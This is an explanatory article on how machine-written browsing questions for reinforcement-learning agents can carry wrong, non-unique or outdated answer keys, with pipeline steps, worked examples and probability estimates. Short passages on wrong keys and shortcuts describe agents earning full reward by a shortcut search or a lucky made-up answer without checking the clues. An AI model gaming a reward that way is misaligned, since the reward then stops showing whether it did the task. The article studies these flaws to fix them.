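# Answer-key validity in synthetic questions for training browsing agents

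## What a synthetic browsing question is and what a valid answer key requires

A browsing agent is a language model that answers questions by using a search engine and reading web pages. The model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it commits to an answer. It has few tools. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave their agents three: a search that returns titles, addresses and snippets; a command that opens a page; and a command that finds a keyword on the open page. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from first search to final answer. Rollouts can be long; *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 170 retrieval calls in failed attempts at one recent set of hard questions.

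Developers improve such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent makes many rollouts, each gets a score (the reward), and training makes the behaviour in the better-scoring rollouts more likely. In the common group-relative form, each rollout's reward is compared with the rewards of other rollouts on the same question. The reward is usually simple. In *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a rollout gets 1 if every step is in the right format and the final answer matches a stored answer, and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for repetitive searching. Because a person or place can have several valid names, a second language model, the model judge, decides whether the two answers match.

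The stored answer is the answer key. The reward calculation doesn't check whether the key is true, so the agent still learns from the reward when the key is false.

### The inverted question

This kind of reward needs questions that are hard to answer but easy to mark. OpenAI's BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that Jason Wei and colleagues released in April 2025, set a pattern for writing them that many later projects follow. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how a human writer first picked an object (a person, a place, a thing), then chose properties that together would single it out, and then asked for the object that has all of them. One question asks for a short-lived television series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father spent more than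 thirty years in law enforcement. None of these clues names anything a searcher could look up directly, but anyone given the title can check it with a cast list and three biographies.

The writers then tested for difficulty. According to *LakeQA* (2026), they checked that up to five simple searches did not turn up the answer and that leading models of the time failed, and they added conditions if another person could find the answer within ten minutes. These checks test how hard the question is, but not whether another television series also fits.

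Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, call this approach "problem inversion" and count BrowseComp as an example. In an ordinary reading-comprehension task, the solver gets a scientific paper and must find the properties of the material it studies. In the inverted task, the solver gets the properties and must identify the material and the paper. They warn that the inverted task may have several correct answers even though its writer started from one document, because the extracted properties may fit other documents too. They check for extra answers by hand, then either add properties to the question or add those answers to the key.

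That warning applies to every inverted question. The writer takes the clues from the answer, so the answer fits them, but this doesn't show whether anything else fits them too. Confirming one candidate takes one check per clue. Ruling out all others would require checking every series, person or paper that might fit, and usually nobody has a list of those. A careful writer can make it likely that the answer is unique, but the method can't guarantee it.

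It is not known how often synthetic questions have more than one valid answer, but even skilled writers often fail to rule out the alternatives. For *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), ten experts wrote Chinese questions in the style of BrowseComp, with instructions to combine conditions so that only one answer would fit. The team removed the easy questions, which left 404. Several AI systems then attempted each question, and annotators checked whether any answers that differed from one another also met every condition. For 115 questions, or 28%, at least one did. This check could catch only alternatives that a system gave, so the true share was probably higher.

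BrowseComp itself looks better, though on weaker evidence. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) matched BrowseComp questions with supporting documents and removed 13 for ambiguous or multiple answers. In one of these, the key was a username credited with a story on an internet forum, but two other usernames shared the credit. However, the annotators' task was to confirm the keyed answer, not to search for other valid answers. *FineVerify* (2026) later reported ten confirmed errors in a subset of 200 questions from the cleaned set, including more questions with multiple valid answers.

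### Why machines write the training questions

Training a browsing agent takes thousands of questions, while a benchmark can get by with a few hundred. The training questions also have to be hard. According to *TRACE* (2026), an agent trained mostly on direct lookups soon learns to issue one or two good searches, and further training then puts little pressure on it to gather information over a longer search or to combine documents. Lu and colleagues used 3,250 questions, 2,234 of them for reinforcement learning and the rest for an initial round of imitation learning. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) used 10,000 for reinforcement learning and another 15,000 for imitation learning.

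People could in principle write that many questions, but Lu and colleagues and *SAGE* (2026) both note that this would be prohibitively expensive. In Chen and colleagues' study, 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours confirming the evidence for 1,005 existing questions and answers, or about 24 minutes per question. At that rate, checking 10,000 questions would take about 4,000 hours, not including the time to write them.

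So language models write them. A pipeline gives the model a seed document (a web page, or an entry in a database of linked facts), and the model turns facts from it into a question whose answer the pipeline already holds. This produces inverted questions in large numbers. *QUEST* (2026) observes that existing research agents largely train on such data, complex questions with a single checkable answer. Training on it can help a good deal. Deng and colleagues raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 57.4% to 75.2% on BrowseComp by having it imitate a stronger model's rollouts on machine-written questions. But the pipeline lacks the annotator who would have thrown out the 115 ambiguous drafts, so software has to do that job.

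### Clues, answer sets and answer keys

A clue is one condition in the question that the answer must satisfy. Deng and colleagues treat each clue c as a test that any candidate x either passes, c(x) = 1, or fails, c(x) = 0. For a set of clues C, the answer set is everything in the world that passes all of them:

Ans(C) = { x : c(x) = 1 for every clue c in C }

The answer key is one entry in a file, and it may not match the question's correct answer. The only evidence in the file about whether they match is what the pipeline put there.

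As an example, the table lists eight invented lighthouses. The question is "Which lighthouse was first lit in the 1870s (clue A), stands more than 30 metres tall (clue B) and has red bands on its tower (clue C)?"

| Lighthouse (invented) | First lit | Height | Tower | Use today | Clues met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrow Point | 1874 | 34 m | red bands | museum | A, B, C |
| Dunvarra | 1871 | 38 m | white | working light | A, B |
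| Skellin Rock | 1878 | 22 m | red bands | working light | A, C |
| Hallin Ness | 1892 | 36 m | red bands | working light | B, C |
| Port Evrin | 1876 | 19 m | white | private house | A |
| Tarnhead | 1859 | 41 m | black | working light | B |
| Osmer Bank | 1903 | 27 m | red bands | hotel | C |
| Vell Island | 1848 | 24 m | grey | ruin | none |

Any one clue leaves four possible lighthouses, any two clues leave two, and all three leave only Carrow Point, which is the answer key. An identifying subset is a group of clues that leaves only one possible answer. Here, the only identifying subset is the full set of three clues.

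The annotation guide in *LakeQA* calls a stated answer sound if everything in it satisfies the condition, and complete if it includes everything that does. "Barack Obama" is a sound but incomplete answer to the question of who has been a Democratic US president. The guide also allows an intermediate step to have an incomplete answer, provided the final combination is correct. Similarly, a single clue may fit many lighthouses, as long as only one lighthouse fits all the clues.

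Deng and colleagues assume in their formal analysis that the full set of clues leaves only the keyed answer. Anyone can verify this for the table by reading its eight rows, but there is no such table for the web. If a ninth lighthouse, lit in 1873, 33 metres tall and banded in red, appears only on a local history society's website, the answer set has two members but the key still lists one.

### The requirements

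A question is fit for training if it meets five requirements:

1. The key is true: the keyed answer satisfies every clue.
2. The key is unique: nothing else satisfies every clue.
3. The key is current: both of these still hold when the agent searches.
4. The question needs the intended search: no cheap route leads to the keyed answer.
5. The judge compares correctly: it accepts the keyed answer under any of its names and rejects everything else.

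An answer key can be false even though the question writer starts from the answer, because a clue may describe something else. Chen and colleagues found a BrowseComp question about a book whose author later returned to acting. The book's author and the person who returned to acting were two different people with the same name.

Uniqueness is harder to establish, because the evidence for it is the failure to find a rival answer. Reviewers for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) have several language models propose a broad pool of candidate answers, then test the question against that pool. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), human validators look for substantially different entities that fit, and ask the writer for another distinguishing clue when the question is too loose. *CMASS* (2026) sets a stricter standard for ruling out a rival. The auditor must cite a fact showing which clue the rival fails, and a search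 that turns up nothing neither rules the rival out nor confirms it. *CMASS* acknowledges that, even under this standard, failing to find another answer does not prove that none exists.

A key that was true and unique when the pipeline stored it can later become false or stop being unique. If the lighthouse question had asked which tower houses a museum, the key would no longer be unique once a museum opened in a second tower. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) therefore requires answers that are stable over time, and *HyperBrowseComp* requires any time-sensitive wording to include a limit, such as a date. Both rules are meant for human writers, so a pipeline has to enforce them some other way.

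The fourth requirement concerns the question more than the key. Suppose the lighthouse question also had a clue D, that the building is now a museum. The key would stay true, unique and current. But clue D is an identifying subset by itself, so an agent could look up lighthouse museums without checking dates, heights or paint. Deng and colleagues point out more generally that an agent only needs to verify enough clues to leave one answer. The minimum effort needed to answer a question therefore depends on its easiest identifying subset, whether or not the writer knew about it.

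Chen and colleagues use grading instructions that describe the stored answer as precise and unambiguous, and tell the judge not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This keeps grading consistent, but a judge that follows the instructions perfectly will also enforce a bad answer key.

A question can meet some of these requirements and fail others, so auditors have to score each requirement separately. When Deng and colleagues audited 150 of their questions by hand, at least 94% of the answers in every final group were correct. But among questions that their test agent had at first failed to solve, only 72% had a unique answer before repair, and 90% did afterward. Some of those questions had looked hard because they allowed more than one answer.

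### Wrong keys and shortcuts

A wrong key and a shortcut corrupt the reward in different ways. Suppose that a language model misreads 1892 as 1872 while writing the lighthouse question and records Hallin Ness as the key. An agent that searches patiently and gives the correct answer, Carrow Point, gets 0, while one that answers Hallin Ness, through the same misreading or a lucky guess, gets 1. Training then discourages correct work and, if an agent ever gives the wrong answer, reinforces whatever led to it. If the question has a second valid answer that the key omits, an agent that finds that answer first also gets 0 for correct work.

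When an agent takes a shortcut, the key and the agent's answer are both correct, so the reward cannot distinguish an agent that established all the clues from one that typed "lighthouse museum" and stopped. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem and a related one, the fortunate hallucination, in which the agent makes up an answer that happens to be correct and also earns the full reward.

The two flaws also produce opposite results when a capable search agent attempts the question. The agent tends to disagree with a wrong key and to agree quickly with a key that has a shortcut. A pipeline that discards questions the agent solves easily will therefore remove shortcuts but keep wrong keys, because a question with a wrong key looks very hard. Discarding questions the agent never solves removes wrong keys but keeps shortcuts, and it also removes the hardest sound questions.

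## How pipelines turn web pages and graphs into questions

Most pipelines build questions from a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In a graph of web pages, the nodes are pages and the edges are hyperlinks. In a knowledge graph, such as the open database Wikidata, the nodes are entities (people, places, films) and the edges are relations, such as "directed by". The pipeline turns a connected group of facts from the graph into an inverted question.

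Du, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSeeker*, describe a pipeline with clearly separated steps. It draws a random page from a web archive and follows some of its outgoing links. The central theme of that first page becomes the answer. A language model reduces the collected pages to a small graph of entities related to the theme, writes a question that takes several edges to answer, and replaces the names in it with vague descriptions. The answer stays the same throughout. Du and colleagues made 11,700 question-answer pairs this way from about 77 gigabytes of web text. They used the pairs only for imitation learning, but pipelines that supply reinforcement learning go through much the same steps: choose a seed, collect linked facts, select part of the graph, pick the answer, write the question, obfuscate it and store the key. (WebShaper and InfoSeek, two other systems, start from a formal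 structure of constraints.)

### Choosing the seed

The first step picks one page or entity, the seed, from an archive or database. The main choice is how famous the seed should be. *REDSearcher* (2026) starts from English and Chinese Wikipedia and drops very short pages, because they contain too little, and very long ones, because their subjects tend to be popular. It also removes lists, glossaries and administrative pages, and uses a language model to separate concrete entities from abstract theories. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, query Wikidata for rare entities.

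Thakur, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted *ORBIT* to cover both familiar and obscure topics. They used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 Wikipedia categories in each of 15 domains, from sport to law, and used the titles of pages in those categories as seeds.

If the seed is famous, a model can probably answer from memory. A rare seed avoids this, but fewer pages mention it, so if one page has an error, another is less likely to contradict it.

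### Collecting linked facts

The second step turns the seed into a graph, and one way to do this is to follow hyperlinks. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on an agent from ByteDance, describes a pipeline that starts at an entity's page, follows a link to a related entity, and writes a blurred description whose answer is the linked entity. The pipeline then repeats this from the linked entity's page, embedding the previous answer in each new question, and a model merges the steps into one long question. An invented walk might go from the Carrow Point lighthouse to its engineer and then to the engineer's birthplace. The finished question would ask for the birthplace without naming the engineer or the lighthouse. If the description of the engineer also fits a second engineer, the question has two defensible answers, but the walk reached only one of them.

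WebSailor builds its graph with a model that gathers text about the seed, using a search engine and a page reader, and extracts related entities from it. The program then moves on to a new entity or returns to an earlier one, until the graph has a preset number of edges. In *WebSailor-V2*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that expanding outward from a seed tends to produce trees, in which paths branch but never meet again, so they added edges between existing nodes. Their graphs have about 30 nodes on average, with 2.5 edges per node, which makes 37 or 38 edges because each edge joins two nodes. A tree with 30 nodes has 29 edges, so eight or nine edges in a typical graph close a loop.

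Lu and colleagues build DeepDive's questions by walking through two existing graphs instead of reading web pages. KILT draws on Wikipedia, and AMiner covers academic researchers and their papers. Each walk takes five to nine steps. At each step, the program considers only nodes with four to eight outgoing edges, because better-connected nodes make answers predictable and poorly connected ones leave no way to continue. A language model then picks the candidate most relevant to the path so far. They argue that facts from a knowledge graph are traceable and objective, which makes the answers more reliable than those a model writes unaided. This is plausible, but it depends on the database entry being correct and up to date.

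Pipelines that read pages can also introduce errors. A model may misread a date or merge two people who share a name. Combining sources can also cause errors. *REDSearcher* collects Wikidata relations and hyperlinked pages in parallel, and gives this mixing as one reason some of its questions are inconsistent with their own graph or answer.

ORBIT generates questions without a graph. Thakur and colleagues give a page title to DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model with web search turned on, which searches, picks facts, and writes the question and answer in one go. This is cheap, since they ran the model through a free chat website, but the model writes the question without first putting the facts into a structured form that software could check.

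### Selecting part of the graph

A question that used all 30 nodes would be unreadable, so the pipeline cuts out a smaller connected piece, called a subgraph. This also saves money. *REDSearcher*, for example, gets dozens of questions from each expensive graph by sampling many subgraphs. The first WebSailor pipeline tried to enumerate every subgraph with a given number of edges. The denser graphs of WebSailor-V2 contain too many subgraphs for that, so Li and colleagues sample them by random walk and use a standard graph-comparison test to keep ones with different shapes.

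Shape affects difficulty. *REDSearcher* measures it by treewidth, a quantity from graph theory that roughly reflects how many unknowns a solver has to keep in mind at once. Its estimate of the reasoning cost is

cost ≈ N · d^(k+1)

where N is the number of steps, d is the number of candidates at each step and k is the treewidth. With ten candidates per step, a simple chain (k = 1) costs about 100 checks per step. A loop (k = 2) costs 1,000, and four unknowns that are all linked to one another (k = 3) cost 10,000. An example of a loop is the question of which 1990 gangster film has a director who cast his own daughter as the main character's daughter. The film, the director and the actress all have to fit together.

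The formula is only a rough guide, because a search engine may return the right film immediately. *REDSearcher* therefore adds a second measure, the smallest number of documents that together contain all the needed facts. If one page contains everything, the agent can skip the intended search whatever the shape of the graph. *SearchArt* (2026) similarly ranks its subgraphs by how densely the nodes connect and how the evidence is spread over different sources.

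Both rankings measure how difficult a question is, but not how many other answers would fit it. A loop in the graph may well help narrow the question to one answer, because any other answer would have to fit both paths around the loop. But extracting a subgraph discards facts, and one of them may have been the only fact that distinguished the answer from a similar entity.

### Picking the answer

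The pipeline then chooses one node, or one attribute of a node, as the answer. In OpenSeeker, the answer is always the theme of the seed page. WebSailor-V2 distributes answers evenly over nodes that play different structural roles in the subgraph. REDSearcher also chooses by position. An answer at the end of a long branch requires the agent to trace a chain, while an answer with many neighbours requires it to check several constraints at once.

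An answer at the end of a branch is less likely to be unique, because only one edge connects it to the rest of the graph. If that edge is "wrote", the author may have written a dozen books, even though the graph contains only one.

DeepDive's answer is an attribute of the last node on the walk, and an attribute can have several values. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* includes a question that shows this problem. It describes a band by its talent agency, its founders' home towns, how its singer joined and the departure of its lead guitarist before late 1975, then asks which record label the band signed with. Bands often sign with more than one label, so an agent could identify the right band and name a label that signed it, but still not match the answer key.

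### Writing and obfuscating the question

A language model then turns the subgraph and the chosen answer into a question. It can leave out a relation, reverse one, or add a detail from memory that isn't in the graph. Any of these errors can make the question describe something other than the chosen answer.

The pipelines next obfuscate the details, because a name left in the question gives the agent something to type into a search engine. In WebSailor, an exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", an institution becomes one whose founder has the initial F, and a figure becomes a market share of less than 1%. DeepDive has Gemini 2.5 Pro blur the details along the whole path. OpenSeeker replaces the entities in the graph with vaguer descriptions, then has a model rewrite the question using them.

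*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* also describes a simpler method that needs only one Wikipedia entity. A language model scores each of the entity's attributes for distinctiveness, the pipeline removes the ones that best identify the answer, and the model rewrites the rest in more abstract terms. The band question came from this method, but it still names the agency and three Scottish towns, which give a searcher plenty to work with.

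Suppose the question about the lighthouses in the table said "first lit in the late nineteenth century" instead of "first lit in the 1870s". Carrow Point would still fit, but so would Hallin Ness, which was lit in 1892 and already meets the other two clues. If a vague clue is true of everything that met the exact clue, blurring can add answers but never remove them, so the key remains true but may no longer be unique.

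Li and colleagues report that, before filtering, OpenAI's o4-mini with browsing tools answered 47.3% of WebSailor's questions correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 38.9%. They inspected the questions by hand and concluded that the scores were low partly because the questions were hard and partly because some had no single answer. They don't report how much each factor contributed, so the scores alone can't show how hard the questions are.

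Other kinds of rewriting can also make the answer key invalid. REDSearcher replaces some facts with clues that require a particular tool, such as "the city about two hours' drive west" of a place, or a scholar with roughly a given number of citations. Several cities may fit the first clue, and the second can become outdated as citation counts rise. WebSailor-V2 adds plausible but false details as distractors, such as the publication year of a different paper by the same author, to train agents to cross-check. If such a detail is used as a clue in the question, the correct answer won't match it.

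Lu and colleagues also had human annotators write questions with OpenAI's o3 model. The annotators had the model attempt each question and threw out any that it got wrong or that had several plausible answers, which left 3,272 question-answer pairs. An agent trained on these pairs scored 22.2% on BrowseComp, compared with 15.3% for one trained on the graph-walk questions. Cleaner answer keys may have contributed, but the annotators also modelled their questions on BrowseComp, which would raise the score on its own.

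### Storing the key

The last step saves the question and the answer as a pair. Li and colleagues state that the WebSailor key always satisfies the clues, even where it isn't the only answer that does. Yet one of the two sample questions they print has a key that looks wrong. The question asks for a piece of music closely associated with a South American capital, with a melody by a composer who trained in western Colombia. The key is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. The error could have been introduced in preparing the paper and be absent from the training file.

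Du and colleagues use a check that could catch such a pair. They give a model the question and the full content of the entity graph, and reject the pair if the model can't derive the key. This tests only whether the key follows from the pipeline's own material, so it can't find a rival answer that appears only on another website.

What the pipeline saves besides the question-answer pair also matters. WebSailor-V2 keeps the search queries and page addresses that led to each entity, so an auditor could trace a doubtful clue to its source. To reward agents for intermediate steps on DeepDive's questions, Zhang and colleagues had a language model split each question back into single facts, with placeholders for the hidden entities. They didn't require an agent to name the same intermediate entities as the pipeline, as long as the cited web pages supported the facts.

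### One question and its facts

Thakur and colleagues print an ORBIT question in a table with the facts that support it. The question asks for the exact running time, in minutes, of an animated film. The film is *The Emoji Movie*, and the key is "86 minutes". The table shows which fact each clue rests on, but it may not show the order in which the model that wrote the question found those facts, because the model started from a page title and its own searches.

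| Supporting fact | Clue in the question | What the wording hides |
|---|---|---|
| *The Emoji Movie* came out in 2017 and takes place in Textopolis, a world inside a phone's messaging app | a 2017 animated feature "set inside a smartphone's messaging application" | the title and the name of the world |
| Its director, Tony Leondis, had made *Lilo & Stitch 2* and *Kung Fu Panda: Secrets of the Masters* | a director known for "sequels to popular children's franchises" | the director and both earlier films |
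| The main character, Gene, can't control his expressions | a protagonist "whose facial expression malfunctions" | the character's name |
| T.J. Miller, in the voice cast, was a lead actor in the HBO sitcom *Silicon Valley* | a lead actor from "a critically acclaimed sitcom" | the actor and the series |
| Sony Pictures Animation won an Oscar for *Spider-Man: Into the Spider-Verse* | a studio that later won an Oscar for a Spider-Man animation | the studio and the exact film |

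The rewriting removed nearly every name but kept the year and the setting. Those two details probably identify the film on their own, because few animated films take place inside a messaging app. Thakur and colleagues estimate the number of reasoning steps by counting verification statements, which gives an average of 4.42 across the dataset. By that count this question takes five steps, although one search may be enough to find the film.

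All five facts help to identify the film, but none of them gives its running time, so the evidence printed with the question doesn't support the key. The key's format is also a problem. ORBIT's reward requires an exact match with the stored answer, which includes the unit even though the question already specifies minutes. An agent that replies "86" gets no reward unless the software removes the unit before comparing.

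ORBIT's writing step produced 44,100 pairs like this one, and later verification cut them to about 20,000.

### Steps and their typical flaws

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a seed | web archive, Wikipedia or Wikidata | one page or entity | the seed is so famous that a model knows the answer, or so obscure that little evidence exists to check it |
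| Collect linked facts | the seed | a graph of entities and relations | a false fact enters through a misread page, a shared name or an outdated database entry |
| Select a subgraph | the graph | a small connected piece | the cut drops the fact that ruled out a rival, or all the remaining facts appear on one page |
| Pick the answer | the subgraph | one entity or attribute | the attribute has several valid values, or its value changes over time |
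| Write the question | the subgraph and the answer | a question with names and dates | the model drops, reverses or invents a relation, so the key no longer fits |
| Obfuscate | the question or its entities | a vaguer question | other entities now fit the clues, or one clue still gives the answer away |
| Store the key | the question and the answer | a question-answer pair | the file contains the wrong answer, or only one of several acceptable forms of it |

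## Questions that more than one answer satisfies

A pipeline takes its clues from the answer, so it can easily confirm that the answer fits without ever looking for a second match. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), for example, every step from the seed entity to the finished question deals with entities on a single path of facts.

*Glasseek* (2026) describes a pipeline that deliberately replaces an entity with a broader concept that fits several entities, so that an agent has to test multiple candidates. The pipeline also requires that the clues in the final question together identify the target, which is hard for a generator to verify when it starts from the target.

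*Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025), the paper behind InfoSeek, calls a question underdetermined if more than one answer satisfies all its clues, and overdetermined if one or a few of its clues are enough to identify the answer. Making clues vaguer to avoid overdetermined questions tends to produce underdetermined ones.

### How many other matches to expect

A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose there are N candidates of the right type, and clue i is true of a fraction pᵢ of them. Assume that the clues are independent, so that passing one makes a candidate no more or less likely to pass another. A random candidate then passes all k clues with probability p = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ. Besides the key there are N − 1 candidates, so the expected number of other matches is

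λ = (N − 1) · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ

The key is unique if all the others fail. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so if the candidates are also independent of one another,

P(unique) = (1 − p)^(N−1) ≈ e^(−λ)

The approximation is very close when p is small. The table applies it to a question about one person among a million.

| Clues true of | Expected other matches | Chance that the key is unique |
|---|---|---|
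| 1 in 50, 1 in 100, 1 in 200 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 5, 1 in 100, 1 in 200 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 50, 1 in 100, 1 in 200, 1 in 20 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 1 in 5, 1 in 100, 1 in 200, 1 in 20 | 0.5 | 61% |

The question in the first row is more likely than not to have a second answer, even though all three clues sound fairly specific. Blurring the first clue so that it fits 1 person in 5 instead of 1 in 50 raises the expected number of other matches tenfold, and the question then almost certainly has more than one answer. Adding a fourth clue that fits 1 person in 20 makes the original question likely to have only one answer, but not the blurred one. Even if each question had a 95% chance of having only one answer, a set of 10,000 would contain about 500 with a second answer.

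Real clues are seldom independent, so each frequency in the product has to be the clue's frequency among candidates that already pass the earlier clues. Suppose the second clue in the first row is true of 1 person in 100 overall, but of 1 in 4 among those who pass the first. The expected number of other matches is 25 instead of 1. If the two clues rarely go together, and only 1 in 1,000 of those who pass the first also pass the second, the expected number falls to 0.1 and the chance of uniqueness rises to about 90%. Clues drawn from one biography probably tend to go together, since a politician usually belongs to a party active in their home region and holds office there. In that case, the simple product overstates the chance of uniqueness.

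Candidates also differ in how likely they are to match. A colleague who uses the same laboratory methods, or another book by the same author, almost automatically fits many of the clues. One such candidate with a 50% chance of matching adds 0.5 to λ, as much as half a million unrelated candidates with a one-in-a-million chance each.

Deng and colleagues note that the number of candidates a clue leaves can't be computed exactly in open web search, because that would require knowing the answer set. They instead use a language model to judge whether a fact is too distinctive, and they prefer facts that aren't. For Marie Curie, they would use "worked at a university in France" rather than her Nobel Prizes in two sciences. This helps prevent shortcuts, but the answer's uniqueness then depends entirely on the combination of clues.

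### A politician described too vaguely

Deng and colleagues also blur the remaining names and numbers in a question. In their examples, Harvard becomes an Ivy League university in the United States, which fits eight universities, and 1863 becomes the second half of the nineteenth century, which covers fifty years. If the candidates were spread evenly over those values, using both changes in one question would multiply the expected matches by 400. The pipeline requires the full question to keep the same answer, but one of their drafts shows how blurring can violate that requirement.

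The draft asks for a person who died 61 years after their birth year and had received several threats. This person belonged to an "institution", evidently a political party, with headquarters in a building from the 1910s. The party was the junior coalition partner of another, and the person held a ministerial post covering economic and communications matters. A last clue concerns someone else who served in the same place, and who worked as a lawyer until 50 years after the larger party's founding. The repair changed three phrases:

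| What the phrase describes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| City of the headquarters | "a certain European capital" | "the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe" |
| Founding of the larger party | "a certain year" | "the mid-20th century" |
| Where the person was a minister | "a region" | "a federated state" |

Before the repair, "a certain year" ruled nothing out, because every party was founded in some year. It also weakened the clue about the lawyer, because the date in that clue depends on the same year. The capital could have been any of more than forty cities before the repair, but only Berlin, Vienna or arguably Bern after it.

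Deng and colleagues say that the draft question also fit an unrelated figure and that the new wording excludes that figure, but they don't show that it excludes everyone else. Their pipeline repairs each draft at most once, so if a second rival turned up afterwards, it would still fit the final question.

### Other answers, other names and other readings

The best-documented cases come from human-written questions. *FineVerify* splits a question into separate conditions and has a model check each candidate answer against all of them. The method normally stops at the first candidate that passes, which would hide any others. The researchers therefore turned early stopping off to audit questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the cleaned version of BrowseComp, and reviewed by hand the questions where several candidates passed. They confirmed six cases, which the table lists along with the forum story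 that Chen and colleagues had removed earlier.

| The question asks for | Answer key | Other answers that fit | How they differ from the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| a book about an addictive substance made from a flower | *In the Arms of Morpheus* | *Opium: A Portrait of the Heavenly Demon* | another book by the same author |
| the lead author of a paper on extracting an element from an organism | Jacek Rojowski | Bożena Muszyńska | another researcher |
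| the team an esports player was "previously on" | Jin Air Green Wings | Ever8 Winners; Seoul | other teams of the same player |
| the author of a story on an internet forum | one username | two more usernames | others credited with the story |
| the first name of a fossil explorer | Sadiq | Muhammad; M. | other parts or forms of one name |
| the name of a pastor | Eno Ebele Jerry | Eno Ebele Eze; Eno Ene-Obong | other names of one person |
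| the name of a crop field | Peaceful Valley | Peaceful Valley Gardens | a longer name for the same property |

Barbara Hodgson wrote two books on opium, and they are true alternatives because both satisfy every clue in the question. The question describes Hodgson as an author whose collection a library bought with money from two people who share a surname, but its only clue about the book is the subject. More clues about Hodgson would not have helped, because they would fit both books.

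The question about the researcher has six clues, some of them very detailed. One describes evaporating a fluid nearly to dryness, transferring it to flasks of 8 to 12 millilitres and diluting it with quadruple-distilled water. Muszyńska's papers also describe this laboratory procedure, so the clue does not identify a single researcher. Clues can be strongly correlated even when they are long and precise.

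The pastor is one person with several names, so the question about her has only one answer. Such aliases need to be handled by the judge or the stored list of names, and adding a clue about her life would not help. They appear in the audit because the checking instructions tell the model not to treat name variants as automatically equivalent. For the explorer, whose full name is Muhammad Sadiq Malkani, the question is partly at fault because "first name" could mean the name that comes first or the one newspapers use.

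An answer can also refer to the right thing at the wrong level of detail. In a fact-checking example from Deng and colleagues, the target is the third season of *The Voice of China*, but a page describes the whole series. The series would be too broad an answer, though hardly a competing one. The crop field may be a milder case. The question asks about the field, but one source uses "Peaceful Valley Gardens" for the nursery and landscaping business that the owners run there. Asking explicitly for a season, or for the business, would settle which level counts.

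An ambiguously worded question may have a single answer under each reading. If "previously on" means the team the player had just left, only one team fits, but all three fit if it means any earlier team. *FineVerify* accepts all three, although rewriting the question as "the team he left to join this one" would have left only one. In their own audit, Deng and colleagues score ambiguous wording separately from uniqueness. They call a question unambiguous if no materially different reading leads to another answer, and unique if no plausible alternative meets all the clues.

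### Adding a clue, storing more answers or asking for all of them

The most common remedy for true alternatives is to add another clue. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) automates this with an "Attacker" that looks for entities that satisfy every current clue but aren't the target. If it finds one, an "Analyzer" adds a clue that rules it out, and the Attacker tries again. The loop ends when the Attacker finds nothing and the question has reached a minimum number of clues.

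Adding a clue that rules out the rival answers keeps the simple one-answer reward. The clue can be very mild as long as the rivals fail it, but a clue they also satisfy is useless even if it eliminates half the population. For Hodgson's books, the year of publication would be enough. The new clue may identify the answer by itself, which makes the question overdetermined, so a pipeline has to check for shortcuts again after each addition.

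Some pipelines try to rule out multiple answers before writing any questions. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds questions from chains of database relations and keeps only relations that lead to one target or nearly one. For example, "author of this book" usually qualifies, but "book by this author" does not. It keeps about 40 of roughly 800 relation types and drops entities with ambiguous names, such as Paris, which could be the city or the figure from Greek myth. This should remove many bad questions, but the paper's list of kept relations includes "award received", "employer", "educated at" and "notable work", and many people have several of each. A question that ends on one of those relations can still have several right answers unless another clue narrows them down.

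The second option is to keep the question and store every valid answer. *FineVerify* does this for all six of its cases, so that any listed answer counts as correct. This option suits an attribute with a few well-documented values, such as a player's former teams, and it's the obvious fix for aliases. It works less well when the clues are too loose. If ten people fit, someone has to find all ten, and an agent that gives a valid answer missing from the list still gets no reward. Each additional accepted answer also makes the question easier, because the agent can stop at the first one it finds.

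A pipeline can instead ask for the whole set. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) includes questions of this kind, and its review checks both that the returned items are valid and that they cover the required scope. Having several answers is then part of the task. The reward becomes more complicated, because an agent may return part of the set. One common score is F1, which Deng and colleagues use on WideSearch, a benchmark with multi-answer questions. It combines precision (the share of returned items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that were returned):

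F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that names two of the player's three teams and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, for a score of 0.8. If the key lists only Jin Air Green Wings, an agent that returns all three teams scores 0.5, while one that returns only the keyed team scores 1. An incomplete key thus penalises the more thorough agent, as it can in a one-answer question.

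Asking for all the correct answers makes most sense when an authoritative list exists, such as the winners of a prize. When a question loosely describes people on the open web, adding a clue is usually better, because the clue only has to exclude the other people who fit, and nobody has to list them all. Neither method shows that every matching answer was found.

### Why a search can refute uniqueness but not prove it

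A single counterexample refutes uniqueness. Once someone finds Hodgson's second opium book and confirms that it meets every clue, they have shown that the question has at least two answers. Proving uniqueness requires ruling out all the other N − 1 candidates. A search engine can't do that, because it returns only a ranked selection of pages, and some candidates may have no page.

Refuting a candidate answer still takes care, because wrong answers often meet most of a question's conditions. In a hand-checked sample from *FineVerify*, Google's Gemini-3-flash marked 67 of 83 conditions as supported for incorrect answers. Human reviewers rejected four of those marks. If the model wrongly accepts the one condition that a candidate fails, it reports a second correct answer that doesn't exist, and the pipeline may then complicate or discard a sound question.

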